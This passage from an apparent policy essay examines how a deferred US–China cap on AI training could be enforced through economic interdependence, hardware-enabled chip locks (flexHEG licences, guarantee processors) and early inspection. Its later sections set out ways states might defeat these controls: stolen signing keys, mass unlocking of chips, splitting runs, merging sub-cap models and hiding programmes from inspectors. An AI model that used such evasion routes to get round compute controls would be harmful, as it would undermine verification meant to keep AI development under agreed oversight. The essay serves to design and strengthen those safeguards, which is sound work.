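| Design | What stops when one side withdraws | How soon | Who is hurt more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres on each other's territory | The owner's remote use of its chips | Within minutes, if the host cuts the power or the network | The side with the larger share of its chips abroad |
| A jointly run facility | All work at the site | At once if both sides must approve each job, or after weeks if one withholds staff or parts | The side with fewer chips elsewhere |
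| Specialization in chips, tools and minerals | New deliveries, while installed chips keep working | Weeks for some minerals, a year or more for chips | The side with smaller stocks and slower substitutes |

France and the United Arab Emirates, which are friends rather than rivals, agreed on a partial version of reciprocal hosting in February 2025. Their plan includes a one-gigawatt AI data centre in France for the Emirates and virtual "data embassies" in both countries, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*.

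If rivals host each other's chips, each could make up for the chips it loses abroad by seizing the ones it hosts. Suppose the United States and China each keep a million chips on the other's territory, and China then breaks the cap. The United States cuts off China's access to the million Chinese chips in America, but China seizes the million American chips on its territory and has as many as before, possibly better ones. The exchange slows a breakout only if the hosted chips will not work for the host, which would require a lock on the chips themselves.

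The International Space Station is probably the best-known jointly run facility. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of its electricity. The partnership survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028. But the station did not prevent the invasion, and the United States has been reducing its dependence on Russia. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022, and a SpaceX capsule did so in November 2024.

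A joint AI facility would have to hold a large part of each country's computing capacity to make much difference. In the earlier example, a breakout took four months and the rival's response took six. If the speed of work is proportional to the number of chips, a country would need a third of its chips in the joint facility for its breakout to take six months.

Specialization already exists on a large scale, though nobody designed it to enforce a promise. Withholding supplies also works slowly against a breakout, because chips already installed will run for years without another delivery. Cutting off minerals can do harm sooner, but mostly outside AI. China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths in April 2025, and in May a shortage of magnets closed Ford's Chicago factory for a week. The shortage would not have stopped a training run in the same city. But rare earths also go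 into AI chips and data centres, as Just Security notes, so a long cut could slow new construction.

### Whether the cost restrains or the signal informs

Trade may keep the peace because both sides would lose that trade if they went to war. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) accept that trading states fight less, but argue that fear of this loss rarely deters them, because an opponent can exploit that fear.

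In their example, states A and B have to divide $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it. War costs A $20 and costs B anything from nothing to $40, but only B knows how much. A offers B $30, which is just enough for B to accept if its war costs are average. Now suppose that peace also brings each side $10 from trade. A can reduce its offer to $20, because B will add the $10 from trade when it compares peace with war. B refuses in the same cases as before, so war is just as likely.

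However, A's best offer on average is $40, not $30, and it leaves a one-in-four chance of war. With trade, $40 is still A's best offer because A now has $10 of its own to lose. Every kind of B now accepts it. The prospect of losing trade can therefore prevent a war if the side making demands would suffer too. This is a reason for an AI agreement to make each side depend on the other.

Gartzke and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which breaking an economic tie shows the opponent that a state is ready to fight. Such a state expects to lose the trade anyway, so it is more willing to give it up at the start. The opponent then makes a better offer, and neither has to fight. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the US government began selling British pounds on 5 November and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund's reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next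 day.

Their statistics cover pairs of neighbouring or major powers from 1951 to 1985. Financial and monetary ties were usually associated with fewer military disputes, while the effect of trade was marginal or insignificant. This fits the signaling account, since investors react quickly to political danger, but they could not observe the signals directly in their data.

The two explanations call for different infrastructure. If the losses from breaking ties restrain states, negotiators should make the ties as damaging to break as they can. If the information a state conveys by breaking ties matters more, they should create ties that a state can cut one at a time. If Washington suspected that Beijing was exceeding the cap, for example, it could shut one shared data centre, at some loss to itself, to show that it takes the suspicion seriously, and still have the others to bargain with.

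This kind of signaling shows resolve, which helps the state that enforces the cap. It does little to reassure others that the state that promised to keep the cap will do so, because even an aggressive government would leave its ties intact until the trigger.

### Chips against minerals

States seldom depend on each other equally. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks make states vulnerable to one another, and that inequalities between states would probably shrink over time. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) reply that large networks tend to form hubs with far more connections than other nodes. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

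To use a network against others, a state also needs suitable laws and institutions at home. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both collect information from the messaging network that banks use for payments and cut other states off from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no domestic means of making companies cut other states off.

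A chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs*. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. For a long time, it was mostly the United States that used chokepoints to pressure other countries. By June 2025, when it announced a framework deal with China, the United States was facing the same kind of pressure, according to *The Weaponized World Economy* in *Foreign Affairs*.

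China rents some of the foreign chips it depends on. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia chips through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

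Computing capacity that China rents abroad has much of what makes a good hostage. China values it, it is outside China, and a provider can switch it off at once. Tan adds that US intelligence agencies might be able to learn about Chinese AI work through American cloud companies, an example of the panopticon effect. But the arrangement gives Beijing no similar hold over American AI, so only China gives a hostage.

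The US has already begun to close this channel with a rule of 16 November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) explains that the rule responds to the complaint that China could rent the computing power it was not allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

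Tan had warned in May that the United States could use this leverage only once. If it refuses most of the licences, Chinese firms will have to find other chips, and Washington will have little rented capacity left that it can threaten to cut off when an AI cap comes into force.

China has kept more of its own leverage in reserve, though it has used some.

- **Seven rare earths:** Exporters have needed a licence for each case since April 2025. China never suspended this requirement, which covers materials for the magnets in electric vehicles and missiles, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.
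- **Wider controls:** In October 2025 China added five more rare earths and extended its rules to foreign products that contain Chinese material. It suspended these measures in November 2025 for a year, and has now extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
- **Gallium, germanium and antimony:** A ban on exports to the United States dates from December 2024. China has suspended it until 27 January 2027 but still forbids sales to the US military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

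None of these measures concerned a promise about AI. China announced the October controls after Washington extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, and American tariffs also contributed. A government that uses a chokepoint in a tariff dispute cannot use it later to enforce a cap on training runs. The two sides would have to reserve some leverage for the AI agreement and trust each other not to use it in the next trade dispute.

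Each time a country restricts exports to put pressure on others, it also weakens its leverage, because buyers find alternatives. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* points out that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths, and that Chinese technology firms found ways round American chip controls.

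### Russian gas and Europe

Few rivals have depended on each other as heavily as Russia and the European Union did in 2021. By the European Commission's count, Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports that year, and Europe bought roughly three-quarters of Russia's gas exports. German governments had long hoped that such trade would make Russia a safer neighbour.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 anyway. It stopped gas deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April, cut the flow through the Nord Stream pipeline to Germany in June and July, and halted it at the start of September. Europe's benchmark gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to above €300 in August 2022.

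| Year | Russia's share of EU gas imports, by pipeline and ship |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 per cent |
| 2022 | 24 per cent |
| 2023 | 15 per cent |
| 2024 | 19 per cent |

Europe bought more gas from Norway and the United States and used less gas overall. Russia could not easily redirect its gas, because the pipelines from its western fields run to Europe. At first, high prices made up for much of the volume Russia lost, so it suffered later than Europe did. Gazprom, its state gas company, reported a loss of about $7 billion for 2023, its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

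Dependence on Russian gas restrained the EU in punishing the invasion of Ukraine, though it had not stopped Russia from invading. The EU did not ban Russian pipeline gas in 2022, and when it cut several Russian banks off from the international payment network, it spared Gazprombank, which handled the payments for gas. If China broke an AI cap, an American government that needed Chinese magnets for its missiles might be just as cautious.

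The parallel is imperfect because Russia expected a quick victory and may have thought Europe too dependent to respond, so a clearer threat might have influenced it more. But a state that expects AI to bring it dominance would expect to gain more than Russia did. Europe also needed more than a year to cut Russia's share to 15 per cent, while a breakout could be over in four months.

### Years to prepare

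Europe had to find most of its new gas quickly, whereas a deferred AI commitment gives each side years to prepare for a cutoff by its rival.

Suppose a country imports all it uses of a certain mineral, and each month buys 10 per cent more than it uses. After 40 months it has four months' supply, enough to last through a four-month breakout. If its own mines can meet half of its needs by then, 20 months of extra buying is enough.

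In May 2020 the United States announced a rule that would stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, but gave them 120 days to finish existing orders. Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The processor was behind the best foreign chips, but it came only three years after the rule. The trigger for a deferred AI commitment may be further away than that, which could give a rival time to replace the technology it depends on.

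Both governments are already working to end their dependence on each other. Tan reports that Beijing has pushed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. By the time AI does half of the research, it may also help engineers find substitutes faster.

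One reply is that a supplier would notice stockpiling because it can see its customer's orders. A sudden jump in orders before the trigger would warn the supplier of a possible breakout, and it could then sell less, demand an inspection or begin its own preparations. On this view, dependence provides useful warning even if it cannot stop a breakout.

But cautious states stockpile too. After the 1973 oil crisis, as Just Security recounts, industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency and required its members to hold emergency reserves. They were guarding against a cutoff, not planning an attack. Russia's central bank openly increased its foreign reserves from under $370 billion at the end of 2015 to more than $630 billion by February 2022. It could have been preparing for sanctions or for another fall in the price of oil. In 2021 Gazprom let its storage sites in Europe run unusually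 low, which many observers saw as pressure to approve a new pipeline.

Negotiators could make stockpiling a clearer warning by agreeing on a limit. If each side declared its stocks and promised to hold no more than, say, 60 days' supply, a larger stock would be a breach whatever the reason. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres fairly easily. Minerals would be harder to check, because the world produces only a few thousand tonnes a year of some rare earths, so a country could hide several months' supply in one warehouse. A limit on stocks also wouldn't stop either side from developing substitutes, and neither government is likely to promise not to open mines or build chip factories.

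## Enforcement built into AI chips before the trigger

Cutting off supplies has little effect on chips a rival has already installed. A more direct safeguard would be to build the training cap into the chips, so that they stop working on any run that exceeds it. Such features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, can report on, limit or block certain uses of AI chips. One that reliably blocked runs above the cap would prevent a breach rather than only penalize it.

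For a deferred commitment, the two governments would agree on the rule at signing and install it, inactive, in every new chip. When the trigger activated the rule, the chips would already be in the data centres, so neither government would have to build or negotiate anything when it was most tempted to break the commitment.

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that chips do the work of a neutral inspector, since no two great powers could agree on one. The design is for general use, so it would need some adaptation to enforce a deferred cap.

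### Why the cap has to be the default

Chip owners control what reaches their chips, so they can block a signed message sent to switch on the cap when the trigger is reached. Petrie and colleagues make this point about remote off-switches, and conclude that the only reliable kind is a licence that expires. An operating licence is a signed digital permit that a chip needs for some or all of its work. If nobody renews the licence, it expires without the chip having to receive a message.

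A deferred cap would therefore have to work in reverse:

1. At signing, the governments agree on the cap, how long each licence lasts and who issues it.
2. Manufacturers put the mechanism in every new chip, with the cap as its default setting.
3. Before the trigger, the issuers regularly renew a licence that lifts the cap.
4. At the trigger, they stop renewing it. The cap applies as the last licences run out.

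To escape the cap, a government would then need a licence it could not forge, whereas under the first scheme it only had to block a message.

Licence length matters a great deal because a device with a three-month licence can run for up to three months without following a new rule, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In the earlier example, a forbidden run took a million chips three months, so a government that renewed its licences the day before the trigger could finish it legally. With two-week licences, the government would complete about 15 per cent of the run, or more if it used more chips.

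Frequent licence renewals are a nuisance for data centres that stay off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne reply that a licence can arrive by any channel, including a data diode, which lets data in but not out.

Another option is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. The owner sets a rule on its own chips that it cannot remove for a fixed period, and others can check that the rule is there. If each side promises to renew well before the period ends, a missed renewal gives the other side some warning. The two sides could also take turns committing small batches of chips, so that neither has to commit all of its chips first. For a deferred cap, the weakness is that the commitment may expire before the trigger occurs.

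### What goes into the chip

| Part | What it does | Why a training cap needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | A small separate processor checks the AI chip's work against the rule | It counts the computation and can halt the chip |
| Secure enclosure | A sealed casing around both processors detects tampering, then erases secret keys or disables the AI chip | The owner could otherwise disconnect the guarantee processor |
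| Interlock | A checkpoint examines and encrypts data entering and leaving the chip | It shows which chips are working together |
| Signed updates | The guarantee processor accepts new rules only with enough valid signatures | The owner cannot delete the cap |

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring H100s would take only about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power.

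A large training run uses many thousands of chips, and no single chip can measure the size of the run. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data, and send the log with any results.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip kept only a running total, it would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With an entry for each chip, the total stays at 3,000. Even for a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

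An owner could also try to split a large run into several small ones by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for large imports, or that the mechanism delay them for months. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations and the delay three months, an owner who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs separated by nine delays, which total 27 months.

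An owner could still train several models separately, each under the cap, and combine them into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single model of the same total size. They recommend setting limits somewhat lower than necessary to account for such workarounds.

### Who signs

The flexHEG design lets its users decide whose signatures a chip requires, and that choice determines whether the cap binds anyone. The required signatures could be the owner's alone or those of a large group of states.

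| Signatures needed to renew a licence | A government that wants to break out | A government that wants to hurt its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Renews its own licences and escapes the cap | Can do nothing |
| Both governments' | Is stopped if its rival refuses to sign | Can cap the rival's chips at any time by refusing to sign |
| Any three of five, with three neutral states | Must persuade two neutral states to sign | Must persuade two neutral states to refuse |

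The third arrangement looks best in theory, but it depends on neutral states that can resist pressure, which are as hard to find here as for custody. Requiring both signatures is simpler, and each side could retaliate if the other abused its power. The retaliation would be uneven, though, because the country with more chips has more to lose.

Changing the rules should be harder than renewing a licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small adjustment within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while a complete overhaul might need a larger one. An update can change who approves later updates, so one careless vote could undo the commitment. For a deferred cap, the safest rule is probably to require both governments to approve any change that loosens it.

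The governments could go further and make the cap impossible to change. But if engineers later found a flaw in it, they could not repair it without the owner's cooperation.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

A chip can carry much of this equipment without enforcing anything. For example, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers, collects data from the chips without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software can show where a chip is and, on newer models, prove that the chip is genuine, but TecnoAndroid adds that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

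A flexHEG set up only to report could certify that a training run stayed under the cap without revealing anything else about the model. But the owner could still exceed the cap and produce no certificate. Reporting therefore helps others detect a breach, but they still have to punish it by some other means.

Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which an agreement can be stable under three conditions:

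- Others detect cheating early enough that the cheat has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race.
- The parties see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if they develop AI without coordination.
- They value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

Automated research threatens the first and third conditions. If breakout takes four months and a response takes six, the cheat's chance of winning could well exceed 75 per cent.

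Enforcement avoids this problem because the forbidden run never finishes, but it needs much stronger physical protection. Reporting needs only a seal that shows signs of tampering, provided that inspectors check it, whereas enforcement needs a casing that disables the chip before the owner can get through the casing, even if the owner no longer cares who finds out.

### How long the old chips matter

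A lock in new chips does not affect old ones. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, every new chip carries the mechanism from today, and nobody retires an old chip. After one year the old chips make up 1/2.5 of the stock, or 40 per cent, so 60 per cent is protected. After two years the protected share is 84 per cent. In general, if the stock grows g-fold a year, the protected share after t years is 1 − 1/gᵗ.

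Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year.

| Growth of the stock | Protected after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (illustration) | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Doubling every ten months (Epoch AI) | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 1.5-fold a year (a slowdown) | 33% | 56% | 70% |

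The Epoch estimate is at least a year and a half old and leaves out Chinese chips. Growth might also slow as data centres run short of electricity, and the old chips would then keep a large share for longer.

These percentages make the situation look better than it is. Suppose a government has five million unprotected chips when the new ones arrive. Three years later, those five million chips may be only 8 per cent of its computing power, but together they could still complete the forbidden run from the earlier example in about 18 days.

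Petrie and Aarne instead ask when old chips stop being useful for the most advanced work. They allow one to four years to add the mechanism to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

Even this may be optimistic under a cap. Old chips normally become obsolete because the leading models keep growing. A cap stops that growth for everyone who obeys it, so a stock of old chips that could train a model just above the cap would stay valuable until the chips wore out. An agreement would have to either register and monitor the old chips, scrap them, or fit them with the mechanism.

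It may be possible to add the enforcement mechanism afterwards. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card that connects chips to the rest of the data centre, because other companies can make the card and operators can swap it. They think this could take two to four years if it proves straightforward. However, an attacker could detach an added part more easily than one inside the chip.

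### How ready the technology is

Progress has been slow by the designers' own standard. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the biggest data centres.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Ansari classed counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and switching a chip off as plausible ideas with no working prototype. A scheme in which several governments must approve each large training run was rated lower, as speculative. Location checks that time how long a chip takes to answer a distant server were rated higher, and could be ready soon.

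Ansari also repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and four more years to spread them widely enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is close to Petrie and Aarne's upper range.

Some components are further along than the full system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail from outside, which gives clues about what the chip is doing but cannot stop it. Nvidia already sells chips with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted during processing and lets a chip prove what software it is running. Both are useful foundations, but neither is a test of a cap on a real training run.

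The production schedule also limits how late governments can decide. Designers must include security features before they send a finished design to the factory, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), so customers have to ask for them years before the chips arrive. If the United States and China waited for signs that the trigger was near, the next generation of chips would probably already be in production without the lock.

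### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring a much weaker mechanism. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

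The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to count them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the department up to a year and allows software, hardware or periodic visits by auditors. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived.

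The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster had nothing in writing.

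Nvidia has since partly confirmed it. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, but it did not say when the requirement would start (Dylan Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

None of this ties American hands, because the act covers chips that leave the United States, and most of the computing power the country could use to break a promise is at home. The act also deals with a chip's location, which has little to do with the size of the model the chip is training. It could still help a later agreement, because Petrie and colleagues expected export controls to create the first big market for secure, verifiable chips. But China would first encounter the technology as an American tool for use against it.

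### Fear of a hidden switch

China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and asked whether its H20 chips, made for the Chinese market, contained a "backdoor". The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and to claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

An agreed lock would raise the same suspicion, and with better reason, because its purpose is to stop chips from working. Ansari considers this suspicion the main objection to remote disabling, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them. American officials would similarly fear a lock that Chinese engineers had helped design.

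Publishing the design would address part of the fear. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that experts from both sides be able to ask for the reason behind every design choice. Because the chips that leave the factory may not match the published design, the paper also proposes putting observers from each bloc in the factories and taking random samples apart. Inspecting one device in every thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. A government would need far more than 1,000 to evade a training cap, so its chance of escaping notice would be tiny.

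If the two sides still distrusted each other, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every AI chip would carry both, and would lock if their answers differed. Neither side could then secretly exempt its own chips, but either could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors that decide by majority, which would need a third supplier that both sides accept.

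Even a government that fully understood the licence system might fear that its rival would withhold licences during a trade dispute. To address this, Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, a list of things that a chip can always do without a licence, such as running in small clusters or using approved models. In a deferred cap, the baseline could allow everything except training above the limit. If the rival then withheld licences, the largest training runs would stop, but banks and hospitals could keep using the AI they already have.

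### The owner has the chip

A government can assign its best laboratories to defeating the enforcement mechanism in its chips for as long as it likes, whereas a company that cheats has to hide from its government. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), existing confidential computing was not designed to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat even the best secure casings available today.

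To break a training cap, a state would have to defeat the lock on a very large number of chips. Suppose unlocking one chip takes a technician an hour, and a government has 1,000 technicians who each work 40 hours a week. They would need 25 weeks to unlock a million chips. That is nearly six months, about as long as the rival in the earlier example needs to notice a breach and respond. If each chip took six minutes, they would finish in two and a half weeks.

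That calculation assumes each chip must be unlocked separately. But a software flaw or a stolen signing key could unlock every chip at once. Thorough outside testing before the trigger would reduce this danger, and dividing signing power among several governments would make a single stolen key less useful.

Designers can also make the lock harder to remove. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker has no single part to defeat. Ansari reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. But the blocks have to be built into the chip from the start, so chips already made would not have them.

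Ansari argues that the realistic standard is evidence of tampering, as with nuclear inspections, because no chip can be completely secure. The argument is persuasive when a government wants to keep its cheating secret, but evidence of tampering helps much less once it has decided to cheat openly.

### Chips that a state makes for itself

The United States cannot lock chips it does not sell. Eastland's report says that Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the best chip it had permission to export there. Another measure attached to the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep more advanced Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months. The fewer American chips reach China, the more it will rely on its own, so a shared cap would need Chinese manufacturers to install the mechanism too.

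Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to make chips can leave gradually by producing them without the lock. They reply that this takes time and that observers in the factories would notice. Outsiders expected Huawei to make 400,000 chips in 2025. Even if each were as fast as the chips in the earlier example, a full year's output would need seven and a half months to complete the run in that example. A country that makes several million chips a year would need far less time, so the argument is weakest for the United States and its partners in Taiwan and South Korea.

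### Deciding that the trigger has occurred

A chip can count operations, but it cannot measure what share of a laboratory's research is done by AI. Petrie and colleagues note more generally that a device cannot determine the purpose of a computation. The people who sign the licences would therefore have to judge AI's share of the research using evidence from outside the chips, such as laboratory records and staff interviews.

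Making the cap the default puts the burden of proof on governments that want to keep training larger models. If the signers cannot agree whether AI does half of all research yet, nobody renews the licences and the cap applies, so these governments have a reason to open their records. If training could instead continue until the signers agreed, the government in the lead would gain by prolonging arguments about definitions.

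The default also makes deadlock dangerous, because a quarrel over Taiwan could stop the renewals years before AI reached the agreed level. A government that feared this would demand longer-lasting licences, which would bring back the risk of a last-minute training run.

One way to limit both problems is to set a final date. The guarantee processor has its own clock, so the governments could agree that the cap applies from, say, January 2033 unless both sign an extension. Neither side could dispute whether the date had arrived, although AI may reach the threshold well before or after it.

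### Automatic penalties and false alarms

A lock in the chips could also provide automatic degradation, a penalty that nobody has to order, and so avoid the problem of a custodian too timid to act. In one licensing scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance until it receives a new one. Five million such chips would do the work of 50,000 at full speed and would take five years to complete the forbidden run. If someone opens the casing, the flexHEG could permanently ruin the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

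Any automatic system will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the chance of a real breach in a given year is 2 per cent, the system detects 90 per cent of breaches, and it has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is then 1.8 per cent and the chance of a false one 0.98 per cent, so about 35 per cent of alarms would be false and could punish an innocent government. This share is high, despite the detector's apparent accuracy, because breaches are rare.

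The harm from a false alarm depends on how many chips it disables. If a faulty sensor destroys one chip, the owner can buy another. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set them off remotely. An alarm that disabled every chip in a country would be far more dangerous, particularly during a military crisis, when the owner might mistake it for the start of an attack.

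A chip should therefore be permanently damaged only if someone physically tampers with it. If the signers suspect a data centre of breaching the cap, they could let its licences lapse while they investigate, and restore them if they find nothing. An innocent owner would lose a few weeks of work. It might also have to choose between staying shut and revealing what it had been computing, and a rival could raise false suspicions to force that choice. Limiting how often each side can demand an investigation would help, but a cheat would then know when its rival had no demands left.

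## Opening AI facilities to inspection early

The signers of a deferred cap will need records and interviews to judge whether AI does half of the research in a country's laboratories. A government could start providing them at signing, years before the cap applies, by letting foreign inspectors count its chips, visit its data centres and question its researchers. Early inspection would hurt any government a little and might badly hurt one with a secret training programme.

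### What a government gives up

An inspector who sees how a laboratory connects its chips or prepares its data may learn how to copy its methods. Even a careful inspector will learn roughly how far ahead the laboratory is, and its rivals would want that information.

Openness also makes the sites easier to attack. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not which cable a saboteur should cut. Inspectors learn where the power supply, cooling plant and guards are, and they meet engineers whom an intelligence service might recruit.

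Inspections also take time, because staff have to escort the visitors, hide unrelated secrets and sometimes stop work. A laboratory with a three-month lead that loses two weeks a year to inspections gives up about 15 per cent of that lead annually.

A government cannot take back a secret once a rival knows it, so that loss is a sunk cost. The time lost to later visits is an installment cost. In the earlier game, where V is 60 and the collapse of the agreement costs 10, neither kind of cost could separate the types.

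### A cost that depends on what there is to hide

That result was based on the assumption that both types lose the same amount by sending a signal. The table uses invented figures to show what changes when an aggressive state also risks exposing a secret programme.

| | Restrained state | Aggressive state with a secret programme |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an inspection that costs either type 8 | −8 | 60 − 8 = 52 |
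| Accepts an inspection that costs the restrained state 8 and the aggressive one 75 | −8 | 60 − 75 = −15 |
| Refuses, and the agreement collapses | −10 | −10 |

If inspection costs the restrained and aggressive states 8 each, both accept it and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces. If it costs the aggressive state 75, that state prefers to refuse, and only the restrained state accepts. Accepting inspection reveals a state's type only when the cost is below 10 for the restrained state and above 70 for the aggressive one.

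The gap closes if the aggressive state can prepare somewhere the inspectors don't go. Suppose 67 of its cost of 75 comes from the exposure of its programme, and it has an even chance of keeping the programme hidden. Its expected cost falls to 41.5, so it accepts the inspection and still expects to gain 18.5. It would refuse only if the inspectors had at least a 93 per cent chance of finding the programme.

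The gap also closes if the aggressive state has not started cheating yet. A government that plans to begin in 2030 has nothing to hide in 2027, so it loses about 8 from an inspection that year, the same as an honest government. Regular visits are more useful than a single early one because they increase what a government would lose by starting a programme later. They have this effect only while the government keeps admitting the inspectors.

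A larger prize is also a problem. If the aggressive state expects V to reach 180 by the trigger, it will accept any cost up to 190 to keep the agreement in force.

Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes later reassurance more credible. Opening its AI facilities to inspection for years might help a government build that reputation, at least until the government becomes too strong for others to constrain.

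### Counting before the cap begins

Early inspection also produces a baseline, a verified record of chips and staff against which inspectors can measure later changes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend locating the chips at one point in time, either through declarations and visits or by watching the factories, and then making sure they stay under observation.

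If a country declares five million chips, receives two million more and scraps half a million, inspectors should find 6.5 million. If they find 5.9 million, the government has to account for 600,000. Without the first count, the inspectors would have no reason to think any were missing.

The first count will miss some chips, but this does less harm if the count happens early, when there are fewer chips. Suppose it misses 3 per cent. If the country has five million chips, the government is left with 150,000 uncounted ones, which could complete the forbidden run in the earlier example in 20 months. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the first count takes place three years later, 3 per cent is about 2.3 million chips, which could finish the run in less than six weeks. The early count keeps this advantage only if inspectors also record every new chip as it leaves the factory.

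Staff records can also help reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the scientists who used to write them were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. A register of leading AI researchers would make such inferences easier, because inspectors could ask where a missing person had gone. But the register would lose some of its value as the trigger approaches, since a secret project that uses AI for most of its research may need few people.

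### What inspectors could check today

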